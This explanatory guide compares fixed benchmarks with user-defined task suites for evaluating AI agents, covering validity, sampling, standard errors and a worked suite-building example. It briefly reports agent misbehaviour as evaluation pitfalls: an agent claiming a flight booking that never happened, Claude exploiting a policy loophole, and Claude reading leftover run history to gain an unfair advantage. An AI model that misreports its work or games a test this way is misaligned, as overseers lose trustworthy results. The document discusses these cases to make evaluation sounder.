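# User-defined task suites for evaluating AI agents, compared with fixed benchmarks

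## Fixed benchmarks and user-defined task suites

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Fixed benchmarks and user-defined task suites are the two broad ways to evaluate one. A fixed benchmark is a set of tasks and a grading method that its makers set in advance and apply unchanged to every agent. In a user-defined task suite, people who want to know how well an agent does their work choose the tasks, and usually judge the results too. For example, a company choosing a coding agent can look up published benchmark scores, or it can give each agent last month's bug reports and review the results.

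The choice between a fixed benchmark and a user-defined task suite matters because the two can rank agents differently. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that several agents near the top of a well-known fixed benchmark ranked in a different order when ordinary users set the tasks and judged the runs.

### What a test consists of

A test of an agent always evaluates the model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, attributes any score to both, so the same model may do better or worse in another harness. The environment is the computer, websites, files and accounts in which the agent acts. Each run produces a trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, did and wrote at each step. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model,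 then decides how well the run went.

Whether a run passes can depend on what the grader checks. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by reporting that it has booked a flight, but the airline's database has no reservation. A grader that reads only the last message would pass this run, while one that queries the database would fail it.

A task has five parts: an instruction, a starting state, permitted tools, a stopping rule and a success criterion. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks, specifies all five.

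- The instruction is a sentence or two in plain language.
- The starting state is a snapshot of a virtual machine (a whole computer simulated in software), often with files in place and windows open, because people tend to want help in the middle of a job.
- The agent may use the mouse and keyboard, and it has special commands to wait, to declare the task finished or to declare it impossible.
- The run stops at either declaration, or after a set number of steps, 15 in the original experiments.
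- A script written for that one task then fetches the relevant file or setting and returns a score between 0 and 1.

The stopping rule affects scores because, under a tight limit, an agent that would have completed a task slowly fails it instead. OSWorld's successor allows up to 500 steps.

People can define tasks for agents without a research laboratory. Harbor, a framework for running agent tests, stores each task as a folder containing the instruction, a configuration file, the environment, a worked solution and the tests. Its documentation recommends maintaining and versioning tasks like a software package. A sample Harbor configuration gives the agent 120 seconds. Someone who types a request to an agent and looks at the result has also run a task with the same five parts, but most of them are unstated. The starting state is whatever happens to be on the computer, and the run stops when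 the user is no longer willing to wait.

### Four questions that separate the designs

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) classifies tests of language models by whether their questions are fixed or regularly replaced, and by whether responses are scored against a known right answer or by human preference. The paper's own system, also called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. For agents, it also matters where the agent runs, because it changes things in its environment, and who writes the tasks, because the writer largely determines whose work they resemble. Agent tests can therefore be compared by who writes the tasks, when the tasks stop changing, where the agent runs, and who or what judges the results.

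Researchers, or people they train, write most fixed benchmarks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) chose the kinds of website for *WebArena* by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories, and annotators then thought up tasks for those sites. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, the successor to OSWorld, XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) also used questionnaires that invited outsiders to describe a task, supply the files and specify the result. Few of these tasks survived, because respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely helped to fill in missing context. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the benchmark. This fits the point Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues make in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that a task has to be precisely specified and automatically checkable before it can go into a benchmark. Much of what people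 ask of an agent is neither, so fixed benchmarks probably leave some of it out.

A fixed benchmark's tasks are fixed only within a version. In its documentation on testing agents, NVIDIA requires a new benchmark version for any change that affects comparisons. The OSWorld team released a repaired edition, OSWorld-Verified, on 28 July 2025 and OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026. On the *OSWorld* website, the team asked people running the repaired edition to compare their results with that edition's updated scores. On Chatbot Arena, the tasks keep changing because every visitor types a new prompt, and the judging can also drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies the voters there, using the fact that many of the models are fixed versions. According to the paper, voters' standards have been rising.

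Testing agents on copies of websites makes the tests more repeatable but less realistic. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own copies because live sites show CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep out automated visitors) and change their content without notice, so two agents tested a month apart would not have faced the same test. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) notes that imitation services can omit behavior of the real ones.

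Anthropic's comparison fairly summarizes the options for judging agents' work. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid work that does not match the expected pattern. Models can judge open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human ones. Human judges are slow and expensive, but they provide the standard for the other two.

User-defined suites can differ on almost any of these questions. They can be public, as in Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts and must first agree that the site may publish them. They also don't have to be live or depend on human graders. A firm can put its own jobs into Harbor folders, keep them on an isolated machine and grade the results with test scripts. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* measured how much work agents needed to complete tasks with transformers, a widely used software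 library that the company maintains. Hugging Face chose the subject for its own purposes, but it ran everything on identical hardware and published a simple harness for others to use.

Fixed benchmarks have also borrowed from user-defined suites. Some tasks in OSWorld 2.0 include a simulated user with limited knowledge who answers the agent's questions, and some deliver new emails while the agent is working. Experts grade the outputs in OpenAI's GDPval, though Kapoor and colleagues point out that people commonly report results from a variant graded by a model. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classes Agents' Last Exam as a "living" task pool, which its maintainers keep renewing. Arena, the organisation that grew out of Chatbot Arena, now publishes Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on people's everyday sessions with agents.

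| Test | Who writes the tasks | When the tasks stop changing | Where the agent runs | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, by Zhou and colleagues | Annotators | Before release | Self-hosted copies of websites | Programs, with a model for answers that allow many wordings |
| *OSWORLD 2.0* | Mostly trained annotators | At each version | A virtual desktop with 31 self-hosted web services | Mostly programs; a model judge for 11.53% of the total score |
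| Computer Agent Arena, by Wang and colleagues | Public users and paid participants | Never | A cloud desktop that the user sets up | The user who set the task |
| Agent Arena, by Arena | People using an agent for their own jobs | Never | Arena's own platform | Users' approvals, complaints and corrections, plus logged tool errors |

### One request, tested both ways

Wang and colleagues illustrate their platform with a user who wants the agent to upload CV.pdf from the desktop to the "Jobs" channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. The same request can become an item in a fixed benchmark or remain a task for that one user.

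For a scripted version, the method of Pysklo and colleagues will serve. They built working replicas of Slack and three other office services, each with a database underneath, and wrote 224 tasks for them. A program copies the database tables before the run and again afterwards, then computes the difference: which entries the agent added, deleted or altered. The task's author has already listed the changes that should appear. For the CV, the list might hold a single line, requiring exactly one new message in "Jobs" with an attachment named CV.pdf. A further rule covers everything else. Apart from fields that the author has told the program to ignore, such as timestamps, any change missing from the list counts as a side effect and fails the run. One stray deletion brings the task's score to zero however much of the job the agent completed. (Agents in this benchmark reach Slack by writing code,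 without a desktop, so the CV task would also need an OSWorld-style snapshot with the file in place.)

Such a check automatically catches an agent that reports an upload it never made, posts to the wrong channel, posts the same message twice, or deletes an old message along the way. Every run starts from the same state, so an agent released next year can take the same test. A replica of Slack also seems to be a reasonable stand-in for the real thing. In *SlackBench* (2026), agents scored about as well with imitation Slack tools as with the official ones, though the official tools had a slight edge in some settings.

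The list is the weak point because it covers only what its author foresaw. If the agent cannot find the file and posts a blank document named CV.pdf instead, a check on the file name passes it. Another agent might upload the right file and add a polite line in a separate message. Most people would be content with that, but the program fails the run for an unexpected change. Published benchmarks contain both kinds of error. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. Anthropic reports that in the successor to *τ-bench*, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but failed the task as written.

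On Computer Agent Arena, the user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop of a cloud computer, for example by adding a CV, and types a request. Two anonymous agents carry out the request at the same time on identically prepared machines. The user watches the recordings, marks each attempt as correct or incorrect, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The platform reveals the agents' names only after the user has made these judgments.

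A user judging the result knows things that no script contains, and so can catch problems that nobody anticipated. The user may notice that the agent took last year's CV from another folder, that the accompanying message would read oddly to a prospective employer, or that the agent opened private conversations before reaching the channel.

However, the user can judge only what the recording shows. Wang and colleagues found that one agent, which called software tools directly as well as clicking on the screen, made errors that were not visible in the replay. Most users would miss a second copy of the CV in a channel that never came into view, but the database comparison would detect it. The verdict also rests on one person's opinion of one attempt by each agent. Another user will have a different CV and different expectations, so it is hard to tell whether a later agent has improved on this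 task or just had a less demanding user. In a comparison run at home, the first agent's upload will also already be in the channel when the second agent starts.

### How the two designs developed

Scripted tests of web and desktop agents emerged in 2023 and 2024. WebArena has 812 tasks, which annotators generated from 241 templates. Agents perform them on working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. The best agent tested, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. OSWorld extended this approach to the whole desktop, where the best model tested completed 12.24% of tasks and people completed about 72%.

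A fixed benchmark can quickly become less useful as models improve. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. OSWorld 2.0, a harder benchmark, was created in response. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the new tasks.

People testing chatbots began voting on answers to their own prompts at about the same time as WebArena appeared. Chatbot Arena started collecting votes in April 2023 and had about 240,000 from some 90,000 users by January 2024. Chiang and colleagues asked users to choose between two answers because they saw no way to get so many people to apply the same marking scheme. By April 2025 the number of votes had passed three million, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

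Users can quickly read a chatbot's reply before voting, but an agent's work may span dozens of screens, so extending the vote to agents meant showing users what the agents did. *BrowserArena* (2025) connected Chatbot Arena's open-source code to agents that operate a web browser, and showed each user an animation of every step beside the final answer. Computer Agent Arena extended the approach to full desktops. Wang and colleagues built it on the software behind OSWorld, so one environment now supports both a fixed benchmark and a user-defined one. Arena dropped the paired vote in Agent Arena (2026). Users do their work with a single agent, while the platform assigns models at random and compares how the sessions turn out.

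## What validity, coverage and reproducibility mean for a set of tasks

Suppose an agent completes 65% of the tasks in a suite. A reader might conclude that it would complete about 65% of similar tasks, that it is good at office work, or that a company should start using it. Each conclusion goes further beyond the result than the last and needs more evidence. Interpreting exam marks raises the same problem, so AI evaluation researchers have borrowed much of their theory from psychological and educational testing.

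### From a score to a decision

In that theory, validity is a property of the conclusion that someone draws from a test, and the same test can support one conclusion and fail to support another. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, summarize the approach of the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who treats a conclusion as the end of a chain of inferences. For an agent, the chain has four links:

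1. From the runs to the observed score. This holds if the grader marked the runs correctly.
2. From the observed score to the expected score, meaning the agent's average over all tasks of this kind.
3. From the expected score to an ability, such as using office software.
4. From the ability to a decision, such as buying the agent.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for the last three links. An observed score is a good guide to the expected score if the tasks are independent of the model (nobody trained it on them), if each task is an independent draw from one population, and if there are enough tasks. Inferring an ability from the expected score also requires that the agent do about as well on other reasonable tests of that ability, and that the tasks capture what matters about it. A decision also depends on what success and failure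 are worth. An agent with a 65% success rate may be useful for drafting letters, where a bad draft takes a minute to discard, and useless for paying suppliers. A failure in any one link can invalidate the conclusion, even if the other links are strong.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. Peh and colleagues list two main threats to it, which go back to the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of the ability, as a test of office work without email would, or its scores may depend on something else, such as whether the agent can produce an unusual file format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score would not predict how the model handles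 larger ones.

### Where each design is weakest

A fixed benchmark is usually weakest at the third link, because its name tends to suggest a broader ability than its tasks measure. According to NIST, the US standards institute, people often make claims about an ability such as mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only accuracy on math problems. A fixed benchmark can have hundreds of tasks and a consistent grader, which help with the first two links, but the tasks are no longer independent of the model if there is contamination (test tasks or their answers reaching a model in training or during the test).

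*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that better tasks alone won't repair this link. On this view, a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from a theory that connects it to other abilities and to things people can observe. A theory of computer use, for example, might predict that an agent good at spreadsheets will also cope with an unfamiliar database program. Testers could check the prediction, and a failure would count against their interpretation of the score. The paper acknowledges that building such a theory is the hard part, especially for something as complex as reasoning.

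The owner of a user-defined suite often does not need the third link. Someone who wants to hand over their own monthly jobs needs to know the agent's expected score on those jobs, and it matters little whether the agent has a general "office work" ability. This fits Freiesleben and Zezulka's point that more general conclusions require stronger conditions and more evidence.

Problems in a user-defined suite tend to arise earlier, when the tasks are chosen. The same person may write the tasks and judge the results, and may have picked whatever tasks came to mind. A user who tests a new agent only on tasks the previous one failed will probably underestimate how well the new agent would do over a whole week of work. Eleven tasks are also very few on which to base a claim that agents in general can or cannot do accounting.

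### Coverage of a stated population of work

Coverage is how well the tasks represent the work that a claim is about. A tester can assess it only when that work has clear limits. For example, a tester could draw tasks from "everything the accounts team was asked to do in October", provided that the team also settles what counts as one task, but "office work" is too vague to sample from. Coverage also depends on whose work the claim is about, since a set of eleven tasks may cover all of one person's work but almost none of the work done in their profession.

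Once the owner has a list, they can draw tasks from it at random, or group it by kind of work and draw from each group. Bean and colleagues recommend both methods and add that a small, well-designed set can be more valid than a larger one. Of the 445 published benchmarks they reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some tasks.

The owner also has to decide how much each task should count. Imagine an accounts department that each month enters 80 invoices, answers 15 expense queries and writes 5 reports. An agent succeeds at 90% of the invoices, 70% of the queries and 20% of the reports. If the three kinds of work count equally, its score is 60%. If every job counts equally, its score is 83.5%, because most jobs are invoices. If the invoices take staff 4 hours a month, the queries 5 and the reports 15, weighting by staff time gives a score of 42%. None of these scores is wrong, but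 the second is the share of jobs that the agent would complete, while the third is closer to the share of staff time that it might save. An owner could give extra weight to jobs where a mistake is expensive. It is best to choose the weights before seeing the results, so that the choice isn't influenced by a preference for one agent.

Sampling can also weight tasks unintentionally. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied samples from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Choosing projects with equal probability, and then tasks within them, gave small projects more influence than their share of the tasks. This lowered the average score by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with the score over all 500 tasks.

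A single example may not represent a whole kind of work. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, has 24 task families with one fixed problem each, so it covers varied objectives but cannot measure how much results vary within a family. The accounts department would have the same difficulty if it tested one invoice and gave it the weight of 80.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and stable rankings

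Repeatability is how closely the same team gets the same result when it runs the same test again. Reproducibility is how closely another team gets the same result from the published description and materials. A person who restores the same private files before every run may have a repeatable test that no outsider can reproduce. Neither property guarantees validity, since the file-name check that passes a blank CV.pdf will pass it every time, whoever runs the test.

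Rankings can be stable even when scores are not. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as graders, separates errors that shift every score from errors that change the order. A strict judge that takes ten points off every agent's score leaves the ranking unchanged, but one that marks down a single agent for its chatty style may change it.

The best evidence for stable rankings comes from image recognition. Researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept their order. Because of results like this, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats rankings, rather than scores, as the main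 contribution of benchmarks.

This is less clearly true of agents, since Computer Agent Arena's users ranked several leading agents in a different order from a fixed benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows mathematically why a longer benchmark may not help. Some models suit some benchmarks better than others, and adding tasks to one benchmark does not average out that advantage. The paper measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real overall differences between models. If models' benchmark-specific advantages vary as much as their overall ability, and differences between harnesses are left aside, reliability on one benchmark cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, even with unlimited tasks. Across four benchmarks, the ceiling rises to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. One person's work is in effect another benchmark that suits some agents better than others, so a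 long public test may still rank agents in the wrong order for that person.

### The standard error of a mean score

Chance affects a score through both the choice of tasks in the suite and the agent's performance on each run. Miller (2024) shows how to separate these two effects in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

Give each task a success chance, the fraction of runs that the agent would pass if it repeated the task indefinitely. These chances differ from task to task, and their variance is the between-task variance. A single run scatters around its task's success chance, because the agent may pass one time and fail the next. The average variance of that scatter is the within-task variance. Taking the mean of k independent runs divides the within-task variance by k but leaves the task as easy or hard as it was. The mean for one randomly chosen task therefore has a variance of (between-task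 variance) + (within-task variance)/k. Averaging over n independently chosen tasks divides all of this by n:

SE² = (between-task variance)/n + (within-task variance)/(nk)

SE is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed mean and the expected score.

For example, an agent graded pass/fail on a large population of tasks might always succeed at half of them and succeed at each of the others in 30% of runs. Its mean success rate would be 0.65. Every task's chance of success differs from that mean by 0.35, so the between-task variance is 0.35² = 0.1225. The within-task variance is 0 for the easy tasks and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the others, so its average is 0.105.

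With eleven tasks run once each, SE² is (0.1225 + 0.105)/11 = 0.0207, so the standard error is about 14 percentage points. A rough 95% range around a score of 65% would run from 37% to 93%. Running each task five times reduces the standard error only to about 11 points, and unlimited runs would still leave it near 11, because repeating a task gives no information about other tasks. With 500 tasks run once each, the standard error is about 2 points. The formula seems to work reasonably well on real data, since it gives 7.5 points for 40 tasks with these variances, and Qiu found a standard deviation of 7.1 points across random samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

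A tester who wants to know about tasks in general should therefore use each run on a new task. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) proves the equivalent result for variants of a programming task, that for a fixed number of runs the mean is most precise when every run uses a new variant. In the example here, 55 runs give a standard error of 6 points if each is on a different task, compared with 11 points for five runs on each of eleven tasks.

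The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, and related tasks add less information. Qiu shows this with school mathematics problems built from templates. Scores on 100 problems varied by 2.7 points from sample to sample when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. How much information is lost depends on how alike the related tasks are. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two projects provided about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Eleven jobs that all use the same spreadsheet may provide far less information than eleven independent ones.

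### When the eleven tasks are all the work

The calculation so far has treated the eleven tasks as a sample. Suppose instead that the owner has exactly eleven jobs to hand over and wants to know only how the agent does on those. No other tasks could have been in the suite, so the between-task term drops out, leaving (within-task variance)/(nk). If the average within-task variance is again 0.105, the standard error is about 10 points with one run per job and 4 points with five.

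| Tasks and runs | Standard error for all tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks, one run each | 14.4 points | 9.8 points |
| 11 tasks, five runs each | 11.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 55 tasks, one run each | 6.4 points | 4.4 points |
| 500 tasks, one run each | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for fixed benchmarks. It calls performance on the benchmark's own items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar items "generalized accuracy". NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, reports that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

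A small suite can therefore support a fairly precise claim about its owner's work but only a very loose one about agents in general. How to allocate runs also depends on the claim. Repeating the same eleven tasks is the only way to get a more precise result for those eleven, but it is a poor way to learn about other tasks.

A suite can also be a random sample from a limited number of jobs. Qiu's calculations multiply the variance between sources by the fraction of sources left out of the sample, and the same correction works for tasks. If the owner has 22 jobs and tests a random 11 of them five times each, the correction halves the between-task term, and the standard error is about 9 points.

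Unequal weights make the result less certain. Suppose one of the eleven jobs takes up half the owner's time and the other ten share the rest equally. With five runs of each job, the standard error of the time-weighted score is about 8 points instead of 4, because half the score depends on one job. The owner can bring it back to about 4 points without extra runs by giving the big job 25 of the 55 runs and each of the others three.

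### If next month's tasks differ

People usually test an agent on October's tasks to predict how it will do in November, when some of the tasks will be new. For those new tasks, October's are only a sample, so the between-task term applies again.

How much this matters depends on how much of the work recurs. Suppose the owner ran each of October's eleven tasks five times and uses the score to predict the agent's average chance of success in November. If all eleven tasks recur unchanged, the standard error of the prediction is about 4 points. If three are replaced by new tasks from the same population, it is about 9. If all eleven are new, it is about 16. That is larger than the 11-point standard error for tasks in general because November's tasks are also a small, variable sample.

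The objection is therefore decisive for someone whose work changes every month, but much weaker for someone who files the same reports. Owners can check their records to see which case applies to them. Even a recurring report will contain new figures, and an agent may handle some figures better than others. Testing the agent on versions from several past months would show whether its results depend on the figures.

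No formula accounts for a change in the kind of work, such as the firm's move to new accounting software, and fixed benchmarks have the same limitation. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) examines how many of a benchmark's tasks testers need to run to reach the same decision as with the full set. It acknowledges that its method cannot estimate performance on future tasks. A standard error of 2 points on a 500-task benchmark applies only to tasks like the ones in it. It does not include the difference in performance between those tasks and November's work, which could be much larger.

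The practical remedy is to keep the old tasks and add new ones. An owner who adds eleven tasks a month will have 66 after six months. Running each task once would give a standard error of about 6 percentage points for work of that general kind, provided the owner reruns the whole set on any new agent.

### Intervals and comparisons with few tasks

People usually calculate a 95% interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which the averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates and found that these intervals were usually too narrow. Even with 100 questions, they contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method fails when an agent passes every task, because the estimated standard error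 is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. If an agent attempts eleven tasks once each, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 100% if it passes all of them and from 35% to 85% if it passes seven. Both intervals treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population. In a suite of this size, one task changes the score by about nine percentage points, so "7 of 11" is more informative than "63.6%".

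An owner who cares only about those eleven tasks has to run each of them at least twice. A single run can't distinguish a task the agent always fails from one it failed by chance, and *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same agent configuration often disagree. Five runs of each of the eleven tasks should not be treated as 55 independent results. Doing so gives a standard error of about 6 points, which is too small for a claim about similar tasks and too large for a claim about the eleven.

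Miller advises against making an agent less random by lowering its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Lowering the temperature changes the model's behavior and may only move the variance from runs to tasks. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering a set of true/false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples.

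Two agents should be given the same tasks and compared task by task. Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the comparison. Suppose each agent runs the eleven tasks five times, with the variances used above and a correlation of 0.5 between the agents' success chances. The standard error of the difference in their scores is then about 12 points for tasks of this kind, compared with 16 if each agent had been given its own random set. For the eleven tasks alone, it is about 6. A 15-point lead would therefore be good evidence that one agent is better at the owner's current work, but weak evidence that it would be better at someone else's.

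## Building a user-defined suite step by step

### The decision

Most of a suite's design follows from the decision it has to inform. For example, a hypothetical five-person research office writes housing briefings for local councils. It is considering having an agent draft its routine work and has two agents to choose from.

A routine job takes a staff member 90 minutes on average, while checking an agent's draft takes 15. If the draft is unacceptable, someone does the job from scratch. If p is the share of drafts that are acceptable, a job takes an average of 15 + 90(1 − p) minutes of staff time. The agent saves time whenever p is above one in six, but the office wants to save at least 30 minutes a job, which requires p to be at least a half. Before running anything, the office writes down a rule that it will try an agent for a month if at least half of the drafts are acceptable and no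 run sends or deletes anything without permission.

The makers of a fixed benchmark can't set such a rule because they don't know what readers will use the score for. They publish one score for everyone, and each reader has to work out how high is high enough. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?*, a guidebook hosted by Hugging Face, similarly says that the evaluations people need depend on who they are and what they are working on.

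### Choosing the tasks

The office goes through its emails from September to November and lists every request that ended in a finished piece of work. It excludes phone interviews and personnel matters, which it would never give to an agent, so the results won't apply to those. That leaves 144 jobs, and the office randomly picks one in twelve of each kind.

| Kind of job | Jobs in three months | Tasks in the suite |
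|---|---|---|
| Updating tables and charts | 60 | 5 |
| Checking figures and references | 36 | 3 |
| Summarizing reports | 36 | 3 |
| Answering data queries | 12 | 1 |

Each task represents twelve jobs, so the share of acceptable drafts needs no weighting. The sample includes only one data query, which is too few to support any conclusion about data queries as a group. That query asks for average rents in a single ward. Nobody publishes those figures, and the agent should report that. The office keeps this task in the suite. Anthropic recommends including cases where an agent should hold back, because a team that tests web search only on questions that need it may end up with an agent that searches for almost everything.

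Published guides disagree about which tasks to pick. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, using the bug tracker and the support queue. This suits a team repairing its own agent, but a set of past failures would understate how much of the office's work an agent can do. Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, draws on experience with Terminal-Bench, a test of agents working at the command line. Most of its first tasks were jobs that contributors had done at work, but Bercovich wants only hard ones. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, likewise wants tasks at the edge of what the best agents can do. Hard tasks help tell the best agents apart, but the office has a different purpose and should include easy jobs in proportion to their share of its work, since it would hand those over too.

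The guides also disagree about how many tasks to include. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many questions with rougher automatic grading over a few graded by hand. Bercovich wants fewer and better tasks, some of which took their author and reviewer more than forty hours. Adding tasks reduces the standard error but doesn't correct a grader that always errs in the same direction, so using many tasks makes most sense for short questions that a program can grade reliably. LangChain's *Agent Evaluation Readiness Checklist* recommends starting with a few tests of an agent's core tasks.

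The office is limited by the time it takes to mark the drafts. Two agents that each attempt twelve tasks three times produce 72 drafts, which take 18 hours to mark at 15 minutes each. With the variances used earlier for the eleven-task suite, the standard error is about 11 points for each agent's score and about 13 for the difference between them. The office therefore adds to its rule that it will choose the cheaper agent if both qualify and their scores differ by less than 13 points.

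A fixed benchmark can draw on far more people's work. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants by similarity. A model checked the 250 largest groups, found 233 of them coherent, and described the typical request in each of those. Developers then built tasks from the descriptions, and four people other than its author reviewed each of the 100 final tasks. The tasks cover much more than one office's inbox would, although none exactly matches any user's own job.

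### The instruction

One of the twelve tasks came from this email: "Please update the rent table in the spring briefing with the new figures and change the text to match. Same layout." The shared folder holds two sets of new figures, a provisional release and a revised one, and the email doesn't specify which to use.

Most benchmark guides would remove this vagueness. Bercovich's rule of thumb is that two experts who read an instruction should write checks that pass the same answers. Anthropic wants the task description to make clear everything the grader checks. It gives the example of tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one place. With a precise instruction, the tester can be more confident that a failure is the agent's fault.

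However, real requests leave many requirements unstated, and some benchmarks grade agents on meeting them. The rubrics in *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of agents that research everyday questions, include requirements that the user never stated but could reasonably expect the agent to meet. Even Bercovich expects an agent to understand what an experienced engineer would.

A sensible test is whether the agent could have found out. A competent new colleague would notice the revised release and use it, so the office leaves the email as it is and requires the revised figures. Suppose instead that the council wants weekly rents and only one member of staff knows this. The office should then add the fact to the instruction, or prepare a reply for an agent that asks. (It should also decide beforehand what other help people may give during a run.)

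For disputed cases, Bercovich suggests adding the missing fact and running the task again. If a very hard task becomes very easy, it was mainly testing whether the agent knew that fact, which makes it a weak benchmark task. The office would still learn that its staff need to put that fact in their requests.

### Files, accounts and software

Each run starts with a copy of the shared folder as it stood on the morning of the request, including old drafts and superseded data. Tidying the folder would make the test easier than the real job. ShellBench keeps clutter for the same reason, and its rubric-graded tasks have a median of 188 files. But the office has to remove the finished briefing and any later document that quotes it. It also sets up a test email account whose contacts are all dummy addresses, so a mistaken message reaches nobody.

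Every run needs a fresh copy of the task environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes left over from earlier runs.

Bercovich rules out live external services so that a task behaves the same whenever someone runs it. The office therefore saves the statistics pages that the tasks need and blocks the rest of the web. This also prevents an agent from finding the finished briefing online, but the suite no longer tests whether an agent can find the right page.

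Ordinary folders and a spreadsheet are enough for twelve tasks. Anyone who wants more automation can reuse existing tasks, environments and tools. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman, 2026), a guide Hugging Face published in November, recommends doing so and spending the effort on subject knowledge and checking instead. Harbor, which stores each task as a folder, is one reusable tool. It runs the agent in a sealed environment, hides the grader until the run is over, and saves the score, outputs and trajectory. *Trying Evals with Harbor Framework* (2026) describes a homemade task in which an agent repairs a billing ledger. Another user's account, *Kicking the Tyres on Harbor for Agent Evals* (2026), recommends Harbor for tightly defined tasks.

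People without a suitable computer can rent one. In *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) tested six models on a large engineering benchmark using only Hugging Face's servers. Willison's (2026) smevals is a small personal tool whose graders run a series of checks, from searching for a phrase to using another model to assess the run.

### Harness and budget

The office should test each agent as the product it would buy. Koc and colleagues ran 18 models in five harnesses each. The median spread in pass rates was 47.9 percentage points across models and only 8.3 across harnesses, but among the five best models it was 7.9 across models and 9.6 across harnesses. So for a buyer choosing among leading models, the harness matters about as much as the model. A benchmark that runs every model in one harness makes it easier to attribute a difference to the model, but a buyer may never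 use that harness.

Time limits can distort such comparisons. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the Hugging Face guide, reports an audit in which changing the harness lowered the same model's accuracy on Terminal-Bench by up to 29.9 points. The gap narrowed when the agents had more time, so differences in speed probably explain much of it. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, warns that very low limits hide useful information. Telling agents how many minutes remained did not help, because they began to behave irrationally as time ran out.

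The office is willing to wait an hour for a draft, so it counts only drafts that arrive within that time. It still lets each run continue for two hours and records when the agent finishes. If many good drafts arrive after 70 minutes, the office can reconsider the limit. A fixed benchmark applies one limit to everybody, which keeps published scores comparable even if the limit suits few users.

### The rubric

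A rubric is a list of separate requirements against which someone marks a piece of work. Here is the office's rubric for the rent table:

| Requirement | Condition of passing? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the briefing exists and opens | Yes | Open the file |
| All 12 rents match the revised release | Yes | A program compares the cells |
| Every sentence that quotes a rent agrees with the new table | Yes | A colleague reads the text |
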